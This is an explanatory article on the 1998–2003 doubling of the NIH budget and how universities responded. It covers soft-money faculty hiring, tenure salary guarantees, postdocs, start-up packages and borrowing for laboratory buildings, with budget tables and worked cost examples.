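# University hiring on grant salaries and laboratory building during the 1998–2003 NIH budget doubling

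## The NIH budget doubling and how US medical research is paid for

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main agency for medical research and the world's largest public funder of it. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled its annual budget from $13.7 billion to $27.2 billion. For the next twelve years, the increases mostly fell short of inflation. Universities and medical schools carry out most of the research that NIH supports. During the doubling, they hired scientists whose salaries depended on grants and built laboratories, partly with borrowed money, so their costs stayed high when the growth stopped.

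NIH began in 1887 as a one-room laboratory and now consists of 27 institutes and centers. Most of them, such as the National Cancer Institute, concentrate on a disease or a field of medicine. NIH also runs its own laboratories, mostly in Bethesda, Maryland, which take about 11 percent of the budget. Nearly 82 percent went to outside institutions in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). That money supported more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 universities, medical schools, hospitals and institutes. The share has changed little in two decades. *NIH in the Post Doubling Era* (Zerhouni, 2006), written by the agency's director at the time, put it at 83 percent.

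Most NIH money goes to a fairly small group of institutions. Yuval Levin reported in *Reforming NIH* (The New Atlantis, 2007) that the top 100 research institutions received 92 percent of grants in both 1998 and 2003. Of the 515 institutions that held direct grants to investigators in 2003, only five had held none before 1998. The added money therefore went mostly to institutions that already had laboratories and grant-winning staff.

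### From application to yearly payment

The standard NIH grant is the R01, which supports one scientist's laboratory for three to five years. The scientist usually proposes the project, but the university formally receives the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (2019) describes how applications are reviewed. A central office at NIH assigns each application to one of the institutes and to a review group of 12 to 22 scientists, no more than a quarter of whom may be federal employees. The group scores the application for scientific merit, and NIH ranks it by percentile against the other applications the group has reviewed in the past year. An advisory council of scientists and laypeople then weighs the ranking against the institute's priorities. Many institutes set a "payline", a percentile cutoff for funding, but the institute's director makes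 the final decision.

A successful applicant does not receive the whole sum at once. Congress appropriates NIH's money one year at a time, and NIH has usually paid its grants in the same way. For the second and later years the scientist sends in a progress report but does not have to compete again. The institute treats those years as a commitment, subject to Congress providing the funds. When the award runs out, the scientist may apply to renew it, this time in competition with other applicants. In any given year about three-quarters of grantees are partway through an award: in 2018 NIH made some 11,000 new and renewed awards and almost 26,000 continuing ones. (In 2025 NIH began to pay for more grants in full at the outset. Congress has limited the use of that method in 2026 to its 2025 level.)

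Each new grant is thus a claim on the next several budgets, and a laboratory that depends on grants has to win funding again every few years. The usual measure of its chances is the success rate, the share of applications reviewed in a fiscal year that NIH funds. Zerhouni notes that an application revised and resubmitted within the same year counts once, and that the rate refers to applications rather than people. Since some scientists submit several applications, an applicant's chance of winning at least one grant is a little higher than the success rate.

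### What a grant pays for

Part of every grant covers direct costs, the expenses of a single project, such as salaries, supplies and equipment. The rest covers indirect costs, which are shared expenses such as buildings, utilities and administration. NIH repays indirect costs by adding a percentage of the direct costs to the grant. In February 2025 it announced that it would cap this percentage at 15 percent. A federal court blocked the cap in April 2025, an appeals court upheld the ruling in January 2026, and Congress kept the older rules in its 2026 appropriations.

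In 2018 the average NIH research project grant, a category that takes in R01s and several related awards, cost about $519,000 a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, 72.3 percent of that was direct and 27.7 percent indirect, or about $375,000 for the project and $144,000 for the university's shared expenses. The second sum is 38 percent of the first. A laboratory with one such grant might have the following budget, in which the totals are the real averages and the split of the direct costs is invented:

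| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Part of the professor's salary | $75,000 |
| Two postdoctoral researchers, a technician and a graduate student | $210,000 |
| Supplies and equipment | $90,000 |
| **Direct costs** | **$375,000** |
| **Indirect costs** | **$144,000** |
| **Total** | **$519,000** |

The $285,000 of pay in this budget is soft money, meaning support that lasts only as long as someone keeps winning outside grants. Hard money comes from the institution's own lasting income, such as tuition, state funds and endowment, and in this example it would cover the rest of the professor's salary. If the grant ends, the laboratory can stop ordering supplies within days. Reducing staff takes longer, and the university may owe the professor some or all of the salary the grant had covered. The building still needs heat and maintenance, and if the university borrowed to build it, the yearly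 loan payments are still due.

### How Congress came to double the budget

In a 1993 editorial in *Science*, three prominent biologists argued for doubling the NIH budget (Sampat 2024, *Doubling Down*), several years before Congress took up the idea. One of them, Harold Varmus, went on to direct NIH for most of the decade.

In January 1997 Senator Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, introduced the *Biomedical Research Commitment Resolution of 1997* (Congressional Record), which called for NIH appropriations to double over the next five fiscal years. Mack also cosponsored a slower plan, a bill by Senator Phil Gramm of Texas to double the budget over ten years, to $25.5 billion by 2007 (*From the Hill*, Issues in Science and Technology, spring 1997). Later that year the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a nonbinding statement in favor of doubling federal investment in biomedical research within five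 years. The budget plan to which senators attached the statement gave health programs $150 million less than the year before, which left no room even for the 2.7 percent increase the president had requested for NIH (*From the Hill*, Issues in Science and Technology, summer 1997).

The money came anyway, largely through the Senate subcommittee that wrote NIH's budget. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, alternated as its chairman and senior minority member as control of the Senate changed hands. Levin in The New Atlantis credits the two with leading the effort from start to finish, across four Congresses and two presidents. In February 2000 they and eleven other senators of both parties submitted *Senate Resolution 253*, printed in the Congressional Record (2000), which called for a $2.7 billion increase in the following year's budget. Congress approved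 an increase of $2.5 billion that December, according to Hollon's *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum*.

Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush both accepted the growth, with different degrees of enthusiasm. Iglehart and Smith (2000), in *Medical Research Funding*, wrote during the debate that key legislators wanted to double the budget in five years and the Clinton administration in closer to ten. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, reverse these positions, with Congress favoring ten years and the administration choosing five. The earlier account is more reliable because it is contemporary and fits the resolutions that senators were then introducing. Bush endorsed the doubling in his 2000 campaign and completed it in office.

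Outside Congress, universities, scientific societies and disease charities supported the campaign. Sampat describes opinion articles across the country with messages that advocates had tested in polls. Supporters argued largely on economic grounds, saying that research would reduce the losses from disease and help the life science industry grow. The Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research Funding's *FY 2002 Proposal*, a lobbying document from a coalition of research organizations, cited a congressional estimate that public investment in NIH returned 25 to 40 percent a year to the economy. The coalition expected that completing the doubling would raise the number of grants to nearly 40,000 and a well-prepared proposal's chance of funding to one in three.

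Congress passed the last installment in early 2003, nearly five months into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. One advocate told Agres (2003), in *Final 2003 funding*, that advocates could "declare victory". By then President Bush had decided to end the large increases in the 2004 budget. Russo, in *The NIH*, described the background as a possible war, a weak economy and fading hopes of federal surpluses.

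### What the doubling was worth after inflation

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service. The US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | NIH budget ($ billion) | Change from previous year | In 2024 prices, biomedical index ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | +7.3% | 29.9 |
| 1999 | 15.6 | +14.3% | 33.1 |
| 2000 | 17.8 | +14.1% | 36.5 |
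| 2001 | 20.5 | +14.7% | 40.5 |
| 2002 | 23.3 | +14.0% | 44.6 |
| 2003 | 27.2 | +16.5% | 50.2 |
| 2004 | 28.0 | +3.2% | 50.0 |
| 2005 | 28.6 | +2.0% | 49.1 |
| 2006 | 28.6 | −0.1% | 46.8 |
| 2007 | 29.2 | +2.2% | 46.1 |
| 2008 | 29.6 | +1.5% | 44.7 |
| 2009 | 30.5 | +3.2% | 44.8 |

The series leaves out emergency money. By far the largest such sum was the $10 billion or more that NIH received from the 2009 economic stimulus act. From 2002 the series includes some funds that NIH passed on to an international program against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Other accounts of the doubling give slightly different totals, such as $13.6 billion for 1998 and $27.1 billion for 2003.

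The last column adjusts for the rising price of research, using the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles this index for NIH from the cost of the staff, supplies and equipment that biomedical research requires. The index's yearly change is how much the NIH budget must change to maintain its purchasing power, according to the NIH Office of Budget's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index* page. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* found that the index rose faster than general inflation from 1998 to 2012.

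In nominal dollars, the 2003 budget was 1.99 times the 1998 budget. The table implies that research prices rose by about 18 percent over those five years, so the real increase was 68 percent (1.99 / 1.18 = 1.68). Freeman and Van Reenen calculated a 66 percent increase in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), using the version of the index available then. To double NIH's purchasing power, Congress would have had to appropriate about $32 billion in 2003, some $5 billion more than it did.

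After 2003, the small yearly increases did not keep up with prices. Freeman and Van Reenen's article in Issues in Science and Technology reports that real spending fell 10.9 percent through 2007, as measured by the biomedical index. The Congressional Research Service, using a June 2025 version of the index, reports a smaller drop for 2007, to 8.2 percent below the 2003 level, and a drop to 11.0 percent below it for 2008. Real spending also fell when adjusted by the consumer price index, which tracks what households pay. On that measure, the two economists found that it was 6.6 percent lower in 2007 than in 2004, and they cited a forecast that it would be 13.4 percent lower by 2009. The forecast predates the 2009 appropriation, which was 3.2 percent higher than the one for 2008.

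The budget declined by either measure, but in 2009 NIH could still buy about 50% more than in 1998. It had lost roughly a quarter of what it had gained in real terms, so the table does not support Freeman and Van Reenen's statement that the decline "largely undid" the gains of the doubling. Such a budget would have posed little threat to an institution that had kept to its 1998 size, but more to one that had hired and built in the expectation of further growth.

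### Warnings before the growth ended

Doubts about the doubling surfaced early, at first over whether the extra money could be handled. In September 1999 the Congressional Research Service held a seminar for congressional staff on what NIH should do with its new money. Michael Stephens, a former staff member of the House appropriations subcommittee for NIH, calculated that the plan would generate $13.6 billion over five years. He said NIH would still have $5.4 billion for new initiatives after paying for more and larger grants, training, new buildings and inflation, and suggested that it might help to build another 25 to 30 major research centers. The journalist Daniel Greenberg thought this unwise and told the audience, "I don't think they can handle the money they have now."

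Greenberg complained about waste and weak oversight. In Iglehart and Smith's account of the seminar, no speaker asked what would happen to the extra grants and centers once the budget leveled off. A former researcher in the audience came closest. He said that under that system "you have to get funded to keep your job," and he knew people who had left science after failing in a single round of grant applications.

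By 2001 the Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research Funding was already considering what would follow the doubling. In its proposal for the 2002 budget, it pointed out that each year's grants create commitments for later years, and warned that scientists would not see research as a plausible career unless Congress met those commitments. It added that work was under way to model the funding NIH would need after 2003. The group had an interest in NIH funding, and its warning served as an argument for continued growth. The proposal also called for more federal money to build and renovate laboratories.

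In June 2001 a news article in *Science*, *NIH Prays for a Soft Landing After Its Doubling Ride Ends*, reported that NIH had already committed most of its 2002 budget to existing grants. The number of new grants might therefore stay at the 2001 level, even though the total budget was still growing by 14 percent. In 2002 David Korn and colleagues published an article in the same journal on the NIH budget in the "postdoubling" era. Anyone planning a laboratory building or new hiring in those two years could have known that the large increases were due to end.

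The published warnings were mostly about a slowdown, so a university that took them seriously could still have planned for a budget that kept up with inflation. Zerhouni later recalled, in a remark that Freeman and Van Reenen quote, that the budget grew at least as fast as prices in even the gloomiest forecasts. As late as October 2002, a senator introduced a *Resolution for the Tripling of Biomedical Research* in the U.S. Senate (2002), which went to committee and would have continued the growth to 2008.

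Congress gave NIH $47.5 billion for 2026. Adjusted for inflation using the biomedical index, that is about 10 percent less than the 2003 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

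## Hiring scientists on grant-funded salaries

US universities and medical schools can charge part or all of a scientist's salary to research grants. They have relied on this practice since the 1950s. It lets them employ several times as many researchers as their own income would support, for as long as the grants last.

### How a grant pays a salary

The salary a grant can pay depends on effort, the share of a person's working time that goes to the project. A professor who spends 40 percent of the year on one NIH grant and 40 percent on another can draw 80 percent of the university salary from the two. The university pays the other 20 percent, which covers teaching, committee work and anything else outside the grants. Fringe benefits, such as health insurance, pension contributions and payroll taxes, are charged in addition, as a percentage of the salary. Salary and benefits are direct costs,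 and the university adds indirect costs to them at a rate it has negotiated with the government.

In the following invented case, a professor earns $150,000 and draws 80 percent of it from grants. Benefits add 30 percent. The indirect rate is 55 percent, roughly the average at private research universities in the late 1990s according to Ehrenberg, Rizzo and Jakubson (2003), in *Who Bears the Growing Cost of Science at Universities?*

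| Item | Grants pay | University pays |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Benefits (30% of salary) | $36,000 | $9,000 |
| **Direct costs** | **$156,000** | **$39,000** |
| Indirect costs (55% of grant-paid direct costs) | $85,800 | – |
| **Total** | **$241,800** | **$39,000** |

Congress also limits the annual salary that universities can use in this calculation for NIH grants. Suppose the limit is $200,000, and a surgeon who earns $300,000 spends half of the year on a grant. The grant pays half of $200,000, or $100,000, and the university pays the other $50,000 of the surgeon's salary for that time. The limit doesn't affect the professor in the table, who earns less than that, but it makes highly paid physicians more expensive for a medical school to employ as researchers.

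### Why the arithmetic favors hiring on grants

If the university paid the professor in the table entirely from its own funds, the post would cost it $195,000 a year in salary and benefits. With grants covering 80 percent, the post costs it $39,000, so $195,000 of its own money can support five professors instead of one. The five also bring in $429,000 a year toward shared expenses. The risk grows in proportion to the number of professors. If all five lost their grants and the university had guaranteed their full salaries, its bill would rise from $195,000 to $975,000, and it would lose the $429,000.

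The indirect money reimburses the university for shared research expenses. A university calculates its rate by dividing those expenses by its direct spending on research, so the $85,800 repays an average share of them. A new laboratory group needs space, electricity, safety inspections and accountants, and if these come to $100,000 a year, the university loses $14,200 on the professor. Ehrenberg and colleagues calculated that at 228 research universities, the share of research spending paid by the institutions themselves rose from 11.2 percent in 1970–71 to 20.7 percent in 1999–2000. The share rose partly because federal auditors became stricter in the early 1990s, after a dispute over Stanford University's charges. The average indirect rate at private universities had been over 60 percent in 1983.

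An extra grant can still leave the university better off in the short run. Once a building is open, most of its costs stay the same whether or not every bench has a scientist, so gaining or losing a grant changes the university's revenue by $85,800 but its expenses only slightly. A university with empty laboratories therefore has good reason to fill them with people who can win grants.

Bourne (2013), a retired professor at the University of California, San Francisco, whose research NIH had supported for nearly 40 years, argued that the federal rules reward this behavior. The government adds indirect costs to a scientist's salary only when a grant pays it. In the example, moving the last $39,000 onto grants would save the university that sum and bring in another $21,450. Universities can also recover some of the cost of new buildings through the indirect rate. Bourne concluded that under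 such rules research institutions "would be crazy not to invest scarce funds in buildings rather than people." The article is an opinion piece and presents no measurements of these effects, but the incentive follows directly from how the payments work. Salaries are especially useful for recovering overhead because federal rules exempt large equipment purchases and some other expenses from the indirect percentage. Those exemptions help explain why the 2018 average for NIH project grants, 38 percent, was well below the 55 percent in the example.

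How much a grant contributes to shared expenses depends heavily on the funder. On the same $156,000 of salary and benefits, a foundation that pays a 15 percent indirect rate would contribute $23,400, compared with $85,800 at 55 percent. *Soft money, hard power* (Krugman and Bayingana, 2025) reports rates this far apart at an unnamed major US school of public health, where the negotiated rate was 63 percent but some grants paid 10 or 15 percent.

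Krugman and Bayingana interviewed 30 of the school's faculty in 2023. Tenure-track professors received about 20 percent of their salary from the school, for teaching and committee work, and had to raise the rest. Faculty outside the tenure track generally had to raise all of theirs. A few professors held endowed posts that paid their full salary. Most of the others drew their salaries from several projects, partly as insurance. One junior member said someone with only one project would go unpaid the month after it ended, but that holding several made it hard to commit fully to any of them. A tenured professor described the faculty as "hunters with a license" and thought the competition sharpened their ideas. Many more said it restricted their work, and senior faculty complained they spent more time managing grants than doing research.

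All 30 interviewees worked in global health, a field with many short projects and foreign partners. The interviewers had set out to ask about decolonization, but the interviewees kept returning to funding. Interviews at one school cannot show how common these arrangements are, although the two researchers describe the 20 percent share as typical of US schools of public health.

### From the Seaborg report to the 1990s

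NIH originally intended its grants to add to the support that scientists received from their own institutions, not to replace their university salaries, according to an internal history from about 1959 quoted by the economist Stephan (2013) in *The Endless Frontier*. The average grant in the late 1940s was about $9,000 and lasted about a year. But at some point in its early years, NIH began to pay part of a professor's salary when asked. The National Science Foundation, the government's funder of basic science outside medicine, would pay for two months in the summer but considered the rest of the year the university's responsibility. Some scientists reportedly preferred NIH grants for this reason. In 1960 the foundation gave way to pressure from college administrators and let grants cover salaries during the academic year.

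In the same year, the President's Science Advisory Committee published *Scientific Progress, the Universities, and the Federal Government*, known as the Seaborg report after the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the panel. The committee wanted the federal government to help pay the salaries of new faculty so that universities could make long-term commitments to them. It also hoped the country's 15 to 20 leading research centers would double in number within 15 years.

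Many university scientists opposed federal pay for senior professors. The committee disagreed but shared one of their fears, that a professor might become "partly or wholly responsible for raising his own salary." In a passage that Stephan quotes, it wrote that a university would create "a most unsatisfactory sort of 'second-class citizenry'" if it made permanent appointments relying on a particular federal project but refused to pay if the federal money stopped.

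The request for general salary support failed, but federal agencies became more willing to pay for the time professors spent on funded projects, and some military agencies would cover a whole salary. Universities thus received federal salary money project by project, the form the committee had warned about, and each university decided for itself what it owed a professor whose project ended. By 1968–69, almost half of the country's medical school faculty received some salary from the federal government.

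University leaders associated with the Seaborg report had acknowledged that a cut in federal funding would put them in a difficult position, but they dismissed the possibility. Federal spending on university research nearly quadrupled in real terms between 1958 and 1968. It then fell 6 percent by 1972, and in 1978 it was only 5 percent above its 1968 level. Universities raised their own research spending by 55 percent between 1968 and 1978, and money from industry, charities and the states also grew, but universities kept paying salaries from grants.

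NIH's budget recovered sooner than most. Bourne calculates that it grew by about 9 percent a year on average from 1970 to 1998, before adjusting for inflation. A medical school that hired scientists on grant money in those years could usually expect more grant money the next year. By the time the doubling began, administrators had nearly three decades of experience suggesting that the risk was worth taking.

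It is less certain how much of their salaries researchers now raise from grants. Stephan wrote in 2013 that medical school faculty, even those with tenure, "routinely cover close to 100 percent of their salaries on grants," and that nearly all other universities expected faculty to cover part of theirs, with Princeton and Caltech among the few exceptions. Stephan cites no survey for the figure. It cannot be true of all medical school faculty, since most treat patients and hold no NIH grant. It is plausible for full-time researchers, though higher than the 80 percent that tenure-track faculty raised at the school of public health.

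### Tenure with and without a salary

Appointments differ in what the institution owes when grants run out. Terms vary from school to school, but the main kinds are as follows.

| Appointment | What the institution owes if grants end |
|---|---|
| Tenured, full financial guarantee | The whole university salary |
| Tenured, partial guarantee | A base salary or a fixed sum |
| Tenured, no guarantee | A continuing position, but no set salary |
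| Tenure-track | Usually salary until the current contract ends or the school decides on tenure |
| Research-track | Salary until the contract ends, and sometimes only while grants last |

If the professor in the earlier example lost every grant, a university that guaranteed the full salary would have to increase its share from $30,000 to $150,000. If it guaranteed only a base salary of $75,000, it would pay $75,000. With no guarantee, the university would not have to pay more than its original $30,000, and the professor would bear the loss.

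Medical schools moved toward the last of these arrangements during the doubling. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents the schools, has surveyed their faculty policies every three years since 1994. AAMC's *The Relationship between Tenure and Guaranteed Salary for U.S. Medical School Faculty* (2010) gives the share of schools with a tenure system in which tenure carried no financial guarantee:

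| Survey year | Basic science faculty | Clinical faculty |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 24% | 29% |
| 2002 | 31% | 36% |
| 2005 | 35% | 38% |
| 2008 | 38% | 41% |

Basic science faculty work in departments such as biochemistry and physiology, and many of them depend on grants. Clinical faculty work in departments such as surgery and pediatrics. The share rose fastest for both groups between 1999 and 2002, when NIH's budget was growing by about 14 percent a year.

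All 126 accredited schools answered the 2008 survey, and 119 of them offered tenure to basic scientists. Of those, only seven guaranteed the whole salary, 37 guaranteed a base salary, and 15 guaranteed a fixed sum or an amount based on an internal or external standard. Another 45 guaranteed no salary, 12 had not clearly defined the guarantee, and three gave other answers. Drexel University's medical school had a category called "tenure of title," an honorary designation with no right to compensation, and the University of South Florida had a similar one.

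The AAMC attributed the change to cuts in state and federal support and to lower income from patients, and did not mention the doubling as a cause. It noted that hard money, or lasting income, made up only 14.7 percent of medical school revenue in 2008. A school with so little of it could not have promised full salaries to a large research staff.

These figures suggest that not every university was locked into high costs. A school without a guarantee had kept the right to cut pay, so its salaries were less of a fixed expense than a building. However, the survey counts schools rather than people, and it does not record whether professors who already had tenure kept their old terms. Deans with the right to cut pay may also have been reluctant to use it on respected colleagues.

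More recent data show a continued shift away from tenure itself. Colby's *Data Snapshot*, written for the American Association of University Professors, which campaigns for tenure, uses federal data to compare medical schools in 2002 and 2023. The share of instructional staff in full-time tenured or tenure-track posts fell from about 39 to 26 percent. The number of full-time tenured posts grew by 7 percent, while full-time posts outside the tenure system grew by 133 percent. Colby also cites William Mallon and Natalya Cox's 2022 survey of 155 medical schools, which found that 18 percent of full-time clinical faculty were tenured or on the tenure track, down from 59 percent in 1982.

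Neither source measures research-track hiring well. Mallon and Cox's figure covers only clinical faculty. Colby's covers all instructional staff, most of them probably clinicians, and may leave out people a school employs only for research. Most of the change also took place after the doubling ended.

### How many scientists the schools hired

The total number of medical school faculty is a poor measure of hiring on grants. According to the AAMC, full-time faculty increased steadily from 1980 to 1999 while the number of schools and students stayed about the same, so teaching explains little of the growth. Much of that growth came from patient care, which brings in fees to pay physicians.

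AAMC's *The Continued Evolution of Tenure Policies for Clinical Faculty* (2007) reports that the number of full-time physicians in clinical departments who were off the tenure track more than tripled between 1985 and 2004, from 8,612 to 27,207. The main job of most of those added was to treat patients. The number of tenured and tenure-track physicians also rose, from 14,026 to 21,921. Growth in non-tenure posts can therefore reflect an expansion of hospitals rather than of research.

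The basic science departments come closer to representing scientists on grant-funded salaries. *Educational Programs in US Medical Schools, 2001-2002*, an annual report in *JAMA*, counted 104,949 full-time faculty, with 18,298 in basic science departments and 86,651 in clinical ones. The basic science total had grown by 3.8 percent, or roughly 670 people, in two years. Over about the same period, from fiscal 2000 to 2002, NIH's budget grew by 31 percent.

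Growth varied widely between departments. Neuroscience departments expanded by 59 percent and genetics departments by 35 percent, while anatomy shrank by 9 percent and biochemistry by 4 percent. Microbiology, pathology, pharmacology and physiology changed by no more than 3 percent. The report gives no cause, but some of the shift may reflect schools moving or renaming existing groups as fields changed. If so, the gains in neuroscience and genetics overstate the hiring.

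*Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports a much larger increase. The number of medical school faculty with PhDs rose by 48 percent from 1993 to a peak in 2004, then fell by 1 percent by 2006. The article links this increase to the doubling, but five of the eleven years came before it. Growth over the eleven years averaged about 3.6 percent a year, nearly twice the yearly rate in basic science departments from 1999–2000 to 2001–02. One possible reason for the difference is that clinical departments also employ PhDs, often to run laboratories, and a count of faculty in basic science departments misses them.

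In the long run, basic science departments have hardly grown. AAMC's *U.S. Medical School Faculty by Rank and Department, 2022* lists 193,896 full-time faculty, of whom 172,549 were in clinical departments and about 19,700 in basic science. The basic science count is only 7 percent higher than in 2001–02. The comparison is rough, because the earlier count came from an accreditation questionnaire and the later one from AAMC's roster of individuals. AAMC cautions that the roster's shares may be reasonably accurate but its absolute numbers may not be. However, *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020* also found almost no growth in basic science departments from 2011 to 2020, while the number of physicians on medical faculties rose by 28 percent.

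Another way to identify researchers is to match faculty to their grants, as Browne (2025) did in *Demographic trends and disparities among NIH-funded medical school faculty in the US* for nearly every full-time faculty member since 1970. In 1970, 2,881 of 24,311 faculty, or 11.9 percent, led at least one NIH research project grant. In 2022, 18,320 of 205,379 did, or 8.9 percent. (The 2022 total is about 11,500 higher than in AAMC's own table, possibly because Browne counted everyone employed during the fiscal year and the table shows a single day.) The number of grant holders grew more than sixfold over those 52 years, but clinical hiring grew faster.

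Browne's count includes only scientists who lead a grant. It therefore omits research-track scientists paid entirely from a colleague's grant, but includes physicians who lead one small grant and earn the rest of their pay from treating patients. No source described here records what share of each person's pay came from grants, so the number of faculty on soft money in 1998 or 2003 remains unknown. Department and tenure status indicate only roughly where a person's pay comes from.

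### Where the extra money went

If the number of basic science professors grew slowly, the additional billions must have gone largely to other things. Part of the money went into larger grants. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares NIH's averages for 1995–1998 with its 2003 figures. The number of awards rose 47 percent, from 7,080 to 10,393, and the average grant grew 23 percent after inflation.

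Established scientists received most of the new awards. Stephan reports that the number of first-time investigators increased by less than 10 percent during the doubling. The share of investigators with more than one R01 rose from 22 to 29 percent. A professor with a second grant needs more people to do the work, and can hire them without the university creating another faculty post.

Stephan also suggests that grants became more expensive because more faculty held soft-money positions and charged a larger part of their salary to grants. Stephan's evidence is that the typical grant's annual budget rose 57 percent, from $247,000 in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009. But the biomedical price index rose about 49 percent over the same years, so the real increase was only around 6 percent. Grants may well have paid for more faculty salary than before, but these totals are not enough to confirm it.

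### Postdocs

A postdoctoral researcher, or postdoc, has a doctorate and works in a temporary research post, usually in a professor's laboratory. Grants pay the salaries of many postdocs, and few are entitled to stay at the university once the money ends. This makes them the easiest scientists to hire when budgets grow.

The number of postdocs in the life sciences increased by almost 33 percent between 1997 and 2008, according to Stephan. Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, found that the number of biomedical PhDs who started a postdoc rose sharply from 1987 to 1997 and again from 2001 to 2009. The second increase began halfway through the doubling and continued for six years after it ended, so the growth did not follow the NIH budget year by year.

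The delay is partly due to the length of a PhD. Universities admitted 23 percent more biomedical PhD students over five years, as Hur and colleagues note, but life scientists then typically spent almost seven years in graduate school. A student who enrolled in 2000 would have looked for a first job in about 2007, when NIH's budget had been shrinking in real terms for three years.

Laboratories that wanted more staff right away had to look abroad. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* attributes most of the rapid growth in postdocs during the doubling to scientists with foreign doctorates, many of whom came to fill temporary research posts. Temporary residents also made up a growing share of new biomedical PhDs, rising from 4.7 percent in 1980 to 30.4 percent in 2007, according to Kahn and Ginther.

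Permanent faculty posts did not increase to match. Even among scientists who won competitive NIH fellowships in 1992–1994, only 27 percent had tenure or a tenure-track post eight years later. They were looking for jobs at an unusually good time, when both NIH and the biotechnology industry were expanding. More of them ended up in industry than in tenured research posts.

More money also seems to have kept people in temporary posts for longer. Hur and colleagues analyzed national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003, with 3,669 responses from biomedical postdocs. They found that US citizens stayed in these positions longer after the budget began to grow, but did not publish more. Foreign scientists with permanent residence published more without staying longer. The researchers suggest that professors with ample funds may have preferred to keep experienced staff, and that postdocs may have used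 the extra time to wait for a faculty job. Because the study compares people before and after a single event, other changes in the job market could explain part of the difference. The data also appear to omit scientists with foreign doctorates, who filled many of the new posts.

### Start-up packages

A new professor usually arrives without a grant and needs results before NIH will award one. Until then, universities fund the professor's work with a start-up package, which can pay for laboratory renovation, equipment, staff and summer salary. Universities typically cannot recover this money through indirect costs, because the professor does not yet have a grant to charge them to.

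People in universities often said in the late 1990s that setting up a young scientist cost $250,000 to $500,000, but nobody had collected systematic data until Ehrenberg and colleagues wrote to 1,031 heads of science and engineering departments in the summer of 2002. Of these, 55 percent replied. The averages for biology are below, with the number of departments in parentheses. "Research I" was the Carnegie Foundation's category for the universities with the most outside research funding.

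| Type of university | New assistant professor | Senior professor |
|---|---|---|
| Private, Research I | $403,071 (14) | $957,143 (7) |
| Private, other | $199,754 (26) | $481,458 (12) |
| Public, Research I | $308,210 (38) | $651,087 (23) |
| Public, other | $172,582 (55) | $438,227 (31) |

Later accounts of start-up packages often use the highest figure for junior faculty. Stephan, for example, gives $403,071 as the average for biology and dates the survey to 2003. That average comes from 14 departments at the richest group of universities. The average across all 133 departments that reported on assistant professors was about $241,000. Packages at medical schools could be much larger. Stephan mentions reports of $5 million or more for a full professor in 2013.

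Because there was no earlier survey, the evidence that start-up packages grew during the doubling is based on impressions. Stephan reports later figures from one private research university, which offered new assistant professors in biology and biochemistry start-up packages worth between $500,000 and $1,178,000 in fiscal years 2008 to 2010. The university often split its offer into a guaranteed amount and a reserve for candidates who had trouble winning a grant within three years.

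Universities funded their own research spending from general income, and undergraduates contributed a little of that money. Ehrenberg and colleagues followed 228 universities from 1976 to 1998. At private universities, each additional $10,000 of the university's own research spending per professor was associated with about half a student more per professor. Their preferred estimate also linked it to $165 more in yearly tuition, at a time when selective private universities charged over $20,000. Both effects were smaller than they had expected.

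Stephan compares the arrangement to a shopping mall. The university builds the laboratories and helps new scientists set up, and the scientists then pay rent in the form of indirect costs and grant-paid salary. The start-up money lasts about three years, after which the laboratory has to support itself. A biologist hired in 2001, during the doubling, would have needed a first major grant by about 2004, the first year of small budget increases.

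## How borrowing for laboratories depends on grant income

A university must build a laboratory before scientists can win grants to work in it. The government then repays part of the cost over several decades by adding a percentage for indirect costs to each grant. Grants usually run for three to five years and building loans often run for thirty, so a university that borrows is relying on grants its scientists have not yet applied for.

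In its early years, Stephan notes, NIH gave universities money for construction to build up their research capacity. Federal construction money largely ended around 1970, and universities have since depended on gifts, state funds, their own reserves and borrowing.

### Paying for the building

Large projects often combine several of these sources. Writing in Cornell Alumni Magazine, the economists Ronald Ehrenberg and Ross Milton describe a $650 million research building at Cornell's medical college in New York. Donors had given more than $400 million, and debt of about $218 million covered much of the rest.

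A university usually borrows by selling bonds, which it repays with interest over an agreed period. Nonprofit institutions in the US can issue tax-exempt bonds for buildings that serve education and research. Investors owe no federal income tax on the interest, so they accept a lower rate. In return, the university can't use the building for taxable activities or as a business incubator.

The interest rate also depends on the university's credit rating. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's look at student demand, reserves, existing debt, operating results and how varied the university's income is. A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive, but not always by much. Around 2013, when interest rates were very low, Ehrenberg and Milton estimated that a change in Cornell's rating would move its borrowing rate by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, or $100,000 to $150,000 a year on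 a $100 million loan.

Short-term borrowing can also turn into long-term debt when gifts fall short. Cornell started two laboratory buildings in the 2000s, one for the life sciences and one for the physical sciences. Its fundraisers expected gifts to cover only part of the cost, but the first published budgets showed gifts covering all of it. Construction began before much of the money had arrived, and the estimated costs rose. The life sciences building received a $50 million gift and opened in 2008, shortly before the financial crash ended hopes of further large donations. Short-term loans that Cornell had planned to repay from gifts became long-term debt. By June 2013 the two buildings accounted for more than a fifth of the main campus's $948 million in construction debt. Research grants repay some of the yearly cost, and the university's general operating budget covers the rest.

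### Which building costs the government repays

A university negotiates its indirect rate with either the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, or the Office of Naval Research, whichever provides more of its research money. The agreed rate then applies to grants from every federal agency (Ledford 2014, *Keeping the Lights On*). HHS's *Review Guide for Long-Form University Facilities & Administrative Cost Proposals* (2001) contains the government's instructions to its negotiators midway through the doubling.

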